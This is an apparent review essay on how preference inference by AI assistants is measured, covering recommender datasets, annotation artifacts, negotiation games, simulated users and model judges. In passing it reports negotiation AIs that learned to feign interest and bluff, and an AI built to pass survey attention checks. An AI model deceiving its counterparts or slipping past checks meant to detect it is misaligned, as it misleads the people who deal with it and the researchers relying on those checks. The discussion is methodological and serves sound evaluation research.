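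*Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (He, Steck and colleagues, 2023) tested a trivial program that names the films already mentioned, starting with the latest, and found that it beat most of the trained systems. People who return to a film are usually just talking about it, so a program that repeats the title isn't recommending anything. When the researchers counted only new films as correct, the trained systems' correct first choices fell by more than 60% on average. In INSPIRED, a smaller dataset of the same kind, more than 15% of the "correct" films were repeats.

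Kostric and Balog (2026) ran seven systems under identical conditions in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*. The table shows how often some of these systems were correct on their first choice.

| System | All films count | Only new films count |
|---|---|---|
| ReFICR | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| ECR | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Copying earlier films | 4.3% | 0% |
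| MESE | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| KGSF | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Repeats occurred in 11.83% of the test turns but accounted for about half of most systems' correct first choices. Picking one film out of thousands is so hard that a few easy cases make up much of the score. Removing the repeats also changed the ranking. ReFICR, which uses by far the largest language model of the seven systems, dropped from joint first to fifth, although it remained the best when each system could name ten films. Most papers still leave repeats in the test data.

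Removing repeats is easy, but the remaining answers are only what another worker recommended, which the seeker may not enjoy. ReDial's seekers also filled in a form saying which films they had seen and liked. Kostric and Balog used it to compute a second score, which gives one point for a liked film and half a point for a relevant film the seeker had already seen, then divides the total by the length of the conversation. With repeats included, ReFICR and ECR tied on first choices, but ReFICR scored 0.074 on this second measure and ECR scored 0.041.

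Some seekers may have had no preference to infer. One ReDial worker, asked about films, replied "Whatever Whatever I'm open to any suggestion." He et al. therefore collected 634,392 conversations from Reddit, where people ask for films because they want to watch one. The first choice of GPT-4, a 2023 model, was right 2.3% of the time on the Reddit data and 4.6% on ReDial, possibly because the Reddit data had more films to choose from and less conversation to go on. The Reddit subset used in the tests averages fewer than two turns per conversation, so it reflects real needs but contains very little interaction.

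### Messages that copy the profile

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) gave each worker an invented profile of about five sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian", and asked pairs of workers to get to know each other. They collected 10,907 conversations in a dataset called PersonaChat. The researchers expected workers to copy from their profiles, so they told them not to and had the software reject messages that contained copied text. They also had other workers rewrite every profile without its main words. For example, "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry".

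The test was to pick a speaker's actual next message from 20 candidates, with or without the speaker's profile.

| Program | No profile | Profile the speaker saw | Rewritten profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word matching | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Trained network | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

Access to the original profile nearly doubled the word-matching program's score, but access to the rewritten one didn't improve it. The trained network gained 19 points from the original profile and less than four from the rewritten one. This difference probably overstates the effect of copying, because the rewriters could change the meaning as well as the words. For example, they could turn "I like basketball" into "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", which is less help in recognising a message about playing basketball.

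Rewritten profiles were also better for training. A network trained on the original profiles scored 30.2% when tested with rewritten ones, slightly worse than with no profile. Training on rewritten profiles raised this score to 35.4% and also raised the score with original profiles from 47.3% to 50.9%.

A smaller test in the same study is closer to preference inference. The word-matching program was given what a person had written to a chatbot and had to tell that person's profile from a random one. It was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that only compares words can therefore appear to know a person well. Experimenters can repeat such a test with rewritten profiles to measure how much of the score depends on shared wording. Assigning preferences as numbers, as Lin and colleagues did in their flight game, gives participants fewer phrases to copy, though they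 still see the names of the features.

### Recognising the writer

A few prolific workers often write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowd workers. One worker had written 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A language model could often identify who had written an example, and adding the writer's identity to its input raised its accuracy on the task from 52.2% to 56.4%.

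Geva and colleagues then tested the model on workers whose writing it had not seen in training. For five groups of OpenBookQA workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. On MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 writers, accuracy was sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower. The new workers might simply have written harder questions, so the researchers moved some of a worker's examples into the training set and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and a similar dataset, which means that much of the difficulty came from the writers being unfamiliar to the model.

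If workers express their own preferences, an AI that recognises a worker's style can recall that person's tastes from training without learning anything from the current conversation. This is one reason to test on people who were not in the training data, especially with datasets like ReDial, where 764 workers produced all the conversations and took part in about 30 each on average. Assigning a new random preference for each game prevents the AI from using style as a clue to θ, but it may still find a familiar worker's messages easier to interpret.

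### Questions that half the input can answer

Some datasets contain clues that often let a program find the answer without reading the whole question. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true, might be true or can't be true, given the first. To build the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, researchers showed workers the first sentence and had them write a second one for each answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program on the second sentences alone. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

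The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a sentence, they often added a word like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something that might be true, they added a reason or purpose. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. They used the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that must be true, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the best clues to that answer. Ellis and Huang's decision not to show participants a sample prompt therefore seems wise.

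More advanced systems seem to have relied on the same clues. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the simple program had got right and 72.7% on the others. Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem, because if researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a clue that the answer is something else. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the answers, or warning workers during data collection when they overuse a pattern.

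*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a later dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a language model. Programs that saw only the second sentence of each example did poorly. But in the last two of the dataset's three rounds, a model trained on it scored about 43% with both sentences and 42% with only the second. A low score on part of the input therefore doesn't show on its own that a test works. The experimenter should also check that some reader does much better with the full input.

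For a flight dataset, this means testing the AI without the messages, without the flights, and with only its own instructions. An AI that has its own goals in the conversation may find clues in those instructions.

### Negotiations with assigned priorities

Negotiation datasets suit preference research because the experimenter assigns each player's preferences and hides them from the other player. Two of the best known are *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) and *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021).

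| | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo |
|---|---|---|
| Items to divide | Five to seven books, hats and balls | Three packages each of food, water and firewood |
| Assigned preference | Random values that add up to 10 points | Random order, worth 5, 4 and 3 points a package |
| Pay | $0.15, plus $0.05 for a maximum score | $2, plus 8.33 cents a point |
| Conversations | 5,808 | 1,030 |

In Deal or No Deal, a player who scored six points earned no more than one who scored three, so players had little financial reason to care about most of their assigned values. CaSiNo's players had more reason to care, because a package of a player's highest-priority item earned about 17 cents more than a package of the lowest.

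The rules of Deal or No Deal also give each player information about the other's values, because every item must be worth something to at least one player. Suppose there are one book, one hat and three balls. If all values are whole numbers, there are 26 ways for a player's values to add up to 10 across the five items. A player for whom the balls are worth nothing knows that they are worth something to the other player, which rules out 11 of the 26 before the dialogue starts. An AI that sees its own values can make the same inference, so its no-information baseline should take those values into account.

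CaSiNo uses a camping trip to get people to give reasons as well as make offers. Before the conversation, players watched a video on negotiating that encouraged them to discuss their preferences, and they wrote down a reason for each assigned priority. One player explained that they needed more water because they went on runs. Preparing these reasons makes the conversations richer, but it also makes players more forthcoming than people who haven't just prepared their reasons. An AI that does well on CaSiNo may therefore get less information about people's preferences in other conversations.

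Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained a model to work out a CaSiNo player's priorities from the conversation. After five of the player's messages, it got the whole order right 64% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing. One of the researchers tried the task on 100 dialogues and scored 75%, against the model's 66%. Many of the errors were unavoidable, because the players had made small talk or mentioned only their highest priority. The model in Cui and Lin's *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) scored 53.8% on a measure that gives early guesses more weight, compared with 48.7% for the 2022 model.

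### What the labels can validate when players bluff

In one of Lewis and colleagues' games, two hats were worth five points each to the AI, and four books and one ball were worth nothing to it. The AI offered the human player the ball in exchange for everything else. When the player refused, the AI took only the hats as an apparent compromise and scored the maximum of 10 points. Anyone who took its first offer at face value would have wrongly concluded that it wanted the books.

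The assigned values are still the right answer key here because they don't depend on what the player says. Researchers can use them to check whether an AI has worked out which items earn a player the most. They can't use them to tell whether a wrong guess came from misreading the messages or from believing a bluff. A correct guess doesn't prove that the AI saw through a bluff either, since a random guess at a player's item ranking in CaSiNo has a one in six chance of being right.

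The labels in CaSiNo also don't capture differences in how strongly players hold their preferences, because everyone's priorities are worth 5, 4 and 3 points. They leave out motives that the experimenter didn't assign, too. Some players gave up their most valuable items out of sympathy, and some who scored poorly were satisfied because they found the other player's reasons convincing. An AI that concludes from this behaviour that a player cares about fairness may be right, but it will get no credit for this when scored against the labels.

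*NegotiationToM* (2024) adds labels for the priorities CaSiNo players have revealed so far, with "Not Given" for the rest. These labels can show that an AI named a priority before it had any evidence, which the assigned order of priorities can't. But if a player who most wants firewood claims to need water most, the label based on the conversation will be water. An experimenter therefore needs labels for both what the player wants and what the player has claimed.

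Bluffing may be rare in the human data. Lewis and colleagues describe their human players as "generally honest", but the AIs they trained to score points learned to feign interest. A method that works on the human conversations may therefore fail against an AI negotiator, or against people with more at stake. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) presents a method that assumes speakers are sincere, and lists deception and bluffing as future work.

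Experimenters can find out when people bluff by asking them to mark their own lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses records of 12 games of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, in which players marked their own messages that contained lies. Deceptive messages about moves made up less than 1.7% of the total. At that rate, 1,000 messages would contain fewer than 17 examples, so a study of bluffing needs either a very large sample or a game that gives people more reason to bluff.

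The final deal can't replace the labels, because players can understand each other and still bargain badly. Cui and Lin's model output its beliefs about the other player's priorities before acting. In 116 of the decisions they examined, it rated the true priority order as the most likely, but in 67 of those its action differed from the one a simple planner would have chosen given the same beliefs.

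### Habits, hints and instructions

People who play the same game many times develop routines. A worker having their thirtieth conversation about films may open with the same three questions and accept the second suggestion to finish sooner. The messages in Deal or No Deal were so repetitive that when two copies of an AI trained to imitate them negotiated with each other, 76% of what the copies wrote appeared word for word in the training data. An AI can learn such routines without learning to interpret a message it hasn't seen before. Experimenters can limit the number of games per person, change partners, and vary the order of the features on the screen. They should also compare people's scores in their first and last games.

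Participants may also do what they think the experimenter wants, which economists call a demand effect. In 2018, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed measuring it by telling some participants that the researchers expect a high response and others that the researchers expect a low one. The behaviour of the two groups gives upper and lower bounds on what people would do without a hint. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which suggests that ordinary demand effects are modest.

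Participants in those tasks did not describe their tastes to an AI, so the effect could be larger or smaller when they do. A flight experiment could use the same method by telling half the travellers that the researchers expect people to explain their reasons, and the other half that the researchers expect short requests. If the AI's score differs greatly between the groups, the score depends heavily on what participants thought the researchers wanted.

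Explicit instructions can matter at least as much as hints. In an early trial of PersonaChat, workers talked about themselves too much, so Zhang and colleagues told them to ask questions as well as answer them. They suspect that the other speaker's profile would have been more useful for predicting messages if they had told workers to focus on the other person's interests. Experimenters should therefore publish their exact instructions, and preferably try a second version.

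### Answers written by language models

Some of the text that researchers collect from people now comes from AI. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people on a popular platform for recruiting research participants and reported in 2025 that 34% said they had at some point used language models to help answer open-ended questions. This figure is not an estimate of how many answers in a typical study are AI-written. They also found that answers from language models were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT.

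In an experiment on preferences, workers who use chatbots to write their messages could make an AI's task too easy. Ellis and Huang found that prompts written by Claude predicted people's choices slightly better than the people's own prompts did. If travellers have a chatbot turn their assigned weights into a message, the test will measure how well one model interprets another's writing. If travellers use their own preferences instead, the task can become too hard, because a chatbot that knows little about the traveller may fill the message with typical tastes.

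Common safeguards offer limited protection. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their prompts, but a participant can also retype a chatbot's answer. Attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, also do little to stop an AI that takes the whole survey. Sean Westwood built such an AI and reported in 2025 that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard checks. People also can't reliably tell when their conversation partner is an AI. Those who negotiated with Lewis and colleagues' AIs in 2017 had been told that they were dealing with humans, and few seemed to realize they weren't, although the AIs were far cruder than today's.

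Software that detects AI-written text can also be wrong about a large share of the messages it flags when most messages are genuine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human ones. It will flag 90 AI-written messages and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged messages will be human-written. If those 45 come mostly from careful writers, excluding these writers will also skew the sample away from careful writers.

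It is better to remove participants' reasons for using a chatbot. Keeping messages short, paying fairly and setting a clear rule about AI use all help. It also helps to ask participants afterwards whether they used AI, with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay. A researcher who needs to be certain can run part of the study in a supervised room and compare the results.

Sometimes the experimenters supply the AI themselves. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of disputes modelled on CaSiNo, paired participants with GPT-4 if no human partner turned up within seven minutes. Anyone using such data should analyse the human-human and human-AI conversations separately.

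### Keeping only the conversations that worked

Researchers usually clean their data before publishing it. The CaSiNo dataset excludes conversations that someone left midway, those with very short messages, and those in which a player could not correctly report their assigned priorities. It includes 36 in which a player walked away from the negotiation. Each exclusion is defensible, but together they leave players who were attentive and willing to talk. Lin and colleagues went further and evaluated their system on only the 91 highest-scoring games.

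Suppose that 60 of 100 conversations are clear and 40 are muddled, and that an AI infers the preference in 90% of the clear ones and 50% of the muddled ones. Its true score is 74%. Now suppose the experimenter keeps only conversations that ended in success, which leaves 90% of the clear ones but only 40% of the muddled ones. The same AI then scores about 81%, because the filter has removed most of the conversations with people who were hard to understand.

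Selection can also create a clue that wasn't in the original data. In a negotiation over three items where each player's favourite is random, the two players have different favourites two times in three. If such pairs reach a deal 95% of the time, and pairs with the same favourite only 60% of the time, a dataset of only completed deals will have different favourites in 76% of its dialogues. An AI that ignores the conversation can still do better than chance by assuming that the other player wants something else.

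Removing failed negotiations can make a test harder. The 2022 CaSiNo model recovered the whole priority order in 69% of conversations where the players' priorities were most alike and 60% of those where they differed most. Players who want the same things have to argue for them, which reveals more about their preferences. If these negotiations also fail more often, keeping only those that end in a deal removes some of the most informative conversations.

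Experimenters should base exclusions on things they measure before the conversation, such as a comprehension quiz. They should report how many conversations they removed and why, along with the AI's score on all conversations, including the removed ones. When a participant disconnects halfway, the AI can still make its predictions from the messages it has, and the experimenter can score those predictions against the participant's assigned preference.

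## Simulated users in place of people

Crowd workers get bored, copy their instructions, have chatbots write their messages and leave halfway through. Many researchers now avoid these problems by having a language model play the participant. But simulated users behave differently from people, so these experiments can overstate or understate how well an assistant would infer real people's preferences.

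### From a private profile to a score

The experimenter starts with a private profile of a user, such as a traveller who wants a nonstop flight, would pay for legroom and doesn't care about the airline. The experimenter gives this profile to a language model and instructs it to play the traveller, with rules about what to reveal. For example, the model may have to answer truthfully but volunteer nothing, or hint at a wish without naming it.

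The assistant under test sees only the traveller's request and later messages. It asks the simulated traveller questions, then recommends a flight. If the flights come from a fixed list, ordinary software can check the choice against the traveller's profile. If the assistant writes free text, the experimenter needs a judge, usually another language model, to read the profile and decide whether the text satisfies it.

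With a simulated traveller, the experimenter knows the preference without having to measure it and can send the same traveller to every assistant. Simulation is also cheap. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on 10,000 scenarios each. Having people play the user in those 210,000 conversations, at five minutes each and $12 an hour, would have taken 17,500 hours and cost $210,000.

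The score depends on the simulated user, the disclosure rules and the judge, as well as on the assistant. If the simulated traveller names every preference as soon as the assistant asks a vaguely related question, a score of 80% mainly shows that the assistant can follow stated preferences.

### What the 2025 tests measured

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants could plan trips from indirect hints. GPT-4o played travellers with two to four preferences for each part of a trip, such as the flight or the hotel. A traveller who wanted a direct flight might mention a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit. The traveller gave a hint when the assistant asked a relevant question, or unprompted if the conversation had stalled for several turns.

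For each part of the trip, the assistant typically had 18 options. Three met all the preferences, ten violated at least one, and five were incomplete or irrelevant. The best-value suitable option earned 1 point, and the other two earned 0.8 each. In the main version, the assistant could submit only one option for each part of the trip. In an easier version, it could submit several and receive the score of the best one.

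| Assistant | Score with one answer | Preferences uncovered | Score with several answers | Preferences uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 27% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 30% | 0.67 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 34% | 0.61 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.21 | 32% | 0.39 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 20% | 0.23 | 26% |

When GPT-4o could give several answers instead of one, its score more than doubled, but it uncovered only a little more than half as many preferences. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains largely to guessing.

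The scores for single answers also need to be compared with random guessing. Picking one of the 18 options at random would earn 0.14 on average, and picking at random after discarding the five irrelevant ones would earn 0.20. DeepSeek-V3's 0.21 is therefore weak evidence that it used what the traveller said. The researchers also made some searches fail, which may have lowered scores for reasons unrelated to inference.

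PrefDisco tests a different kind of preference, how people want an assistant to explain something. Li and colleagues took problems from ten existing tests of mathematics, science and social reasoning and paired them with 100 invented people. Each pairing has a short list of relevant attributes, such as technical jargon or reassurance, with a preferred level and a weight for each. A judge grades the reply on each attribute, up to 5 points, and the score is the weighted sum of the grades. If a patient gives plain language a weight of 0.7 and reassurance 0.3, a reply graded 4 and 2 on them scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

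Each model answered without any information about the person, after asking questions for up to five turns, and with the full profile in front of it. Li and colleagues then calculated how much of the possible improvement the questions achieved:

100 × (score after asking − generic score) ÷ (score with full profile − generic score).

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), the result was negative, meaning the replies suited the person less well after the model had asked questions. An earlier workshop version of *PrefDisco*, with 22 models, reported 42.6%, so the exact share is not very reliable. Six of the 61 negative results were within one point of zero. The formula can also magnify small differences. For example, if the full profile raises a score only from 3.0 to 3.1, a drop from 3.0 to 2.9 after asking counts as −100.

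The models asked only about one and a half questions on average. Those that asked more tended to do better, but when Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions, longer conversations improved the replies on social reasoning and made them worse on mathematics and science. The full-profile condition helps explain why asking more did not always help. Models solved 65.2% of the problems when answering normally, 61.8% when given the profile, and 60.1% after asking questions, so most of the loss came from adapting to known preferences rather than discovering them.

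The test by Tsaknakis and colleagues that included restaurant recommendations in Mumbai also covers text summaries and 20 Questions. Results varied widely by topic. With three hidden preferences, the four assistants succeeded in 87–93% of medical conversations but only 17–50% of shopping conversations. GPT-4o-mini identified a hidden fruit 93% of the time when told that the object was a fruit, and 20% of the time when not told.

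All of these scores come from models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they are weak evidence of how well current assistants perform. The designs remain useful, particularly the comparison with a full profile.

### Tests in which the AI cannot ask

Some tests give the AI a record of earlier conversations instead of a user to talk to. Every AI sees the same evidence, so skill at asking questions can't affect the result. But these tests also can't measure whether an AI would notice missing information and ask about it.

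*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 such histories in which a person's preferences depend on the situation. In one, a researcher wants classical methods emphasised in papers with one colleague and computational methods in papers with another. The AI reads eight past conversations and a new request, then states the preference that applies.

The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 65% of the relevant details, and 49% of the details it stated were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, rose from 56% to 76% when Kim and colleagues gave it only the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right evidence. Most models did better when a preference had changed over time. The relevant conversations tended to come last in those histories, and models gave the most weight to recent conversations. An experimenter should therefore vary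 where the relevant evidence appears.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test called RealPref, with 100 invented people and 1,300 preferences. The people express their preferences in four ways, from direct statements to remarks about experiences scattered over several conversations. Models did worse as preferences were expressed less directly and as the history grew longer.

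Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can reveal the answer. If someone dislikes spicy food, three of the four dishes may be spicy, and an AI can pick the odd one out without reading the history. Models scored far above chance on these questions. Their scores were usually closer to chance when they saw one option at a time and had to decide whether it suited the person.

Both tests still depend on simulated users, because language models wrote the conversations. Using a fixed history prevents differences between conversations, but it doesn't make the evidence more realistic.

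### The same task for different people

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with live simulated users. It evaluated 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 806 tasks in health consultation, coding, mathematics tutoring, financial advice, customer service and travel.

Several simulated users bring the same task to each assistant. Each user has a private card describing their character and needs, such as wanting plain language or wanting to compare options before deciding. A neutral user has the same facts but no card. In every area except mathematics, Deng and colleagues save the assistant's first reply and reuse it for all the users, so the conversations diverge only once the users start to behave differently.

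They report three separate scores. The task score measures whether the assistant did the job, for example by running the code it wrote. The needs score measures whether the assistant met the needs the user expressed, with half credit for partial success. The fidelity score measures whether the simulated user kept to its card and the facts of the case.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average task score (80.5 out of 100), and GPT-6 Astra had the highest needs score (91.3). Success rates could differ widely between types of user. On the same customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with 95% of customers who doubted themselves but 72% of those who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues picked out this gap because it was the largest, so it isn't typical.

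In one medical case, how many of the relevant questions the assistant covered depended heavily on what the simulated patient volunteered. The patient, whose eyesight was changing, asked GPT-6 Sol to focus on the next steps, and the assistant did so without learning most of the relevant history. It covered 27% of the questions a good consultation should address. When a more forthcoming version of the same patient volunteered past measurements, coverage rose to 69%. Both conversations received a perfect needs score.

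The needs score counts only needs that the user has voiced and the assistant has had a chance to address, so an assistant that never draws out a need can't lose points for missing it. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the assistant infers hidden preferences. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 on needs in the health tasks, but from only 291 of the 1,000 planned conversations with users who had cards, because there was nothing to score in the others.

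### A flight recorded before the traveller had a say

The travel tasks reuse 67 of UserBench's scenarios, each covering two parts of a trip, with four preferences per part. Choices earn 1, 0.8 or 0 points, as before. The assistant has to record each choice with a special command and can't change it afterwards. It gets no points for a part without a recorded choice.

In one case, a traveller asked for the cheapest flight from New York to Los Angeles that met their preferences, without saying what those were. GPT-5.5 immediately recorded a $280 Southwest flight. The traveller then said they wanted American Airlines and lounge access. The two later identified the best flight, which the traveller could have heard about only from the assistant, but GPT-5.5 could no longer record it. It also failed to record a rental car, because the traveller wanted a large boot and the listings didn't mention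 boot size.

GPT-5.5 scored zero with all six versions of the traveller because they shared the same first reply. The score correctly penalises an assistant for committing too soon, which would matter to a real customer, but it gives no credit for what the assistant learned afterwards.

The rule can also reward an assistant that has learned nothing. GPT-5.5 recorded a flight in its first reply on 19 of the 67 tasks. Eleven of these flights were wrong, five were suitable and three were the best available. Those three earned full marks before the traveller had stated any preferences.

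The overall results have the same problem, as these five assistants show:

| Assistant | Share of choices recorded | Average credit per recorded choice | Task score | Needs score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92.5% | 93.6% | 86.6 | 85.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 95.2% | 79.7 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 83.8% | 64.2 | 91.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1% | 95.5% | 44.0 | 94.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.5% | 94.9% | 38.4 | 88.8 |

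Gemini 3.7 Flash scored nearly twice as high as GPT-6 Astra because it recorded twice as many choices, although the choices Astra recorded were slightly better. Across 19 assistants, the correlation between the task score and the share of choices recorded was 0.99. Of the 1,501 conversations that scored zero, only four did so because the assistant recorded two wrong options. When an assistant left a choice open, it had mentioned the best option at least 74% of the time. Deng and colleagues recognise the problem and leave these task scores out of their overall ranking.

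Credit per recorded choice isn't a clean measure of inference either, since a cautious assistant records a choice only in easy cases. A better design would have every assistant privately rank all the options at the end of each conversation, even if it has booked nothing. The experimenter could then score inference separately from the decision to commit.

Even the lowest of these scores, MiniMax M3's 38.4, is above the 33 that GPT-4o achieved on the same scale in 2025. But Deng and colleagues made the simulated travellers talk more naturally, stopped searches from failing, and used only a subset of the original tasks. The newer models are probably better at the task, but we can't tell from these scores how much better.

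### How simulated users distort the evidence

Simulated users often repeat their profiles, much as crowd workers do. The Mumbai visitor told all four assistants "I avoid eating spicy foods entirely", repeating its profile almost word for word. Qian and colleagues avoided this by preparing 902 indirect statements for 82 preferences. They also checked that each statement clearly implied its preference, so assistants had to interpret hints but seldom had to weigh ambiguous evidence.

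A simulated user may also disclose a preference that the assistant didn't ask about. In one of Tsaknakis and colleagues' summarising tasks, the text was a news story about an injured dog. The assistant asked whether the summary should focus on the dog's survival or on the resilience of animals in general. The user's instructions were to answer only what the assistant asked, but it replied that it wanted the medical details, which was the first preference in its profile. The assistant therefore learned the preference despite asking a poor question.

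The task is far easier when simulated users are more open. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let users comment on draft summaries as well as answer questions, success rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. An assistant can learn from such comments what to fix, and so succeed by trial and error. UserBench's unprompted hints have a similar effect and mainly help assistants that ask poor questions. Qwen3-8B obtained 18% of the travellers' preferences from these hints and only 11% through its own questions. Experimenters who use such hints should report preferences obtained from hints separately from those obtained through questions, as Qian and colleagues do.

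Simulated users also make up preferences. The Mumbai visitor's only listed preference was an aversion to spicy food, but the visitor told one assistant that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, another that it wanted to explore the cuisine of Maharashtra, and a third that it wanted butter chicken and biryani. The judge scored only the aversion. An assistant that paid attention to everything the user said was therefore also learning preferences that changed from one conversation to the next.

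In the rental-car task, the preference that counted was the number of seats, and the boot appeared only in the background description. Yet the simulated traveller mentioned the boot in 113 of 114 conversations, turning a background detail into a requirement that no assistant could check. The assistants recorded a car in only 36 of those conversations.

A simulated user's behaviour can depend on which model plays it. One of Deng and colleagues' travellers prefers short, simple replies and a recap before deciding. This traveller voiced 8.6% of its needs when GPT-6 Luna played it, and 67.1% when GPT-5.6 Sol played it in a run with a single assistant. It lowered the task score by 1.4 points on average with Luna and by 14.8 with Sol. The assistants were not the same in both cases, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference. But an experimenter who uses only one simulator cannot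 tell how much the results depend on it.

### When the user, the judge and the assistant are related

A model may understand another copy of itself more easily than it understands a person, as GPT-5 did in Jones and colleagues' tangram games. If the same kind of model plays both the traveller and the assistant, the two may share associations that a real traveller lacks.

A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. Deng and colleagues mostly used GPT-6 Luna to play the users, judge the replies and audit the users' behaviour, and Luna was also one of the 20 assistants. OpenAI's models took the top four places for needs and, in the travel tasks, had the six highest rates of meeting all the needs that the cards marked as critical. Their replies were also shorter than most competitors', which may have pleased users who wanted brevity. Deng and colleagues couldn't separate this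 effect from favouritism. In Kim and colleagues' study, Claude models wrote most of the data and a Claude model came first, so the researchers looked for a similar bias, but they found no evidence of one.

Auditing the simulated users is only a partial check. In the five areas with an overall verdict, 95.7% of conversations passed, meaning that the user kept to its card and the facts, but a user can do both and still behave unlike any real person. The auditor was also inconsistent. In 14 conversations, a traveller who had asked for a 17:00 train accepted one at 19:00, and the auditor rejected two of these conversations and approved the other 12.

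Judges make mistakes too. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models check whether their judge, GPT-4o, had followed its instructions. By majority vote, it had done so in 74% of conversations, compared with 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for a small Mistral model. GPT-4o was clearly the best choice of the three, but failing in about a quarter of conversations is still a high error rate.

A judge's mistakes matter more when a test stops at the first approved answer. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad answers. If the errors are independent, an assistant that gives ten bad answers has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance, or about 40%, of getting at least one approved. Judging only the final answer would keep the chance at 5%.

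A judge is more trustworthy when people have checked its decisions. In Kim and colleagues' check of 230 items, GPT-4o's agreement with the majority of human annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.769, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In Li and colleagues' check of PrefDisco, the attributes a model picked as relevant to a person and problem matched the majority view of three annotators only 61.5% of the time, and guessing would have matched about half the time. So the answer key may not describe anything a person would want, even though the experimenters wrote the preferences themselves.

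Where possible, the assistant should choose from fixed options so that no judge is needed. Otherwise, the simulated user, judge and assistant should come from different model families, and people should grade a random sample of the answers.

### Comparing simulated users with people

Researchers need to compare simulated users with real ones to show that they behave like people, because agreement between a judge and human annotators doesn't show this. Deng and colleagues note that SimulatorArena (2025), which covers mathematics tutoring and document writing, and Eval4Sim (2026) evaluate simulators against human judgments or reference conversations.

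Matching rankings of assistants by simulated and real users, a common summary of such comparisons, can hide a large difference in what the scores mean. Suppose three assistants score 85%, 75% and 65% with simulated users and 60%, 50% and 45% with people. The rankings are identical, but if an AI that knew nothing about these people would also score 45%, the third assistant has learned nothing about them, despite scoring 65% with simulated users. Rankings also agree more easily when the assistants differ greatly in general ability. An experimenter should therefore compare the two kinds of user on how far each assistant improves on the no-information baseline and how many preferences the users reveal per message.

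Assistants can also score lower with artificial users than with people. In Qiu and colleagues' study, untrained models did better at first with real travellers than with simulated ones. In Moore and colleagues' study, o3 persuaded people far more often than it persuaded a programmed bot. An assistant that fails with an artificial user may therefore still succeed with a person.

Simulated users are still very useful as a cheap first screen. They can show that an assistant books before asking, ignores a preference it has just heard, or scores no better with a conversation than without one. They also let the experimenter find faults in the task, such as the missing boot sizes, before paying participants. And the experimenter can repeat a conversation with one line of the profile changed, which makes it easier to find out what caused a failure.

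Relying on simulated users alone is much harder to defend. The people who are hardest to understand contradict themselves, forget things, misread questions or haven't yet decided what they want, while a simulated user usually has a short list of settled preferences and expresses them fluently. Making the simulated user vaguer or more forgetful doesn't solve the problem unless the experimenter knows how vague and forgetful real users are.

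A reasonable plan is to test every assistant with at least two simulators from different model families, then test the promising assistants and a few of the failures with people. Including some failures lets the experimenter find out whether an assistant that does poorly with simulators works well with people. If two assistants rank differently depending on the simulator, that comparison should be among the first to repeat with people.

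## Scoring recovery against an ideal observer

The ranking of assistants also depends on how the experimenter scores them, and reasonable scores can disagree about which assistant is best.

### Four scores for the same predictions

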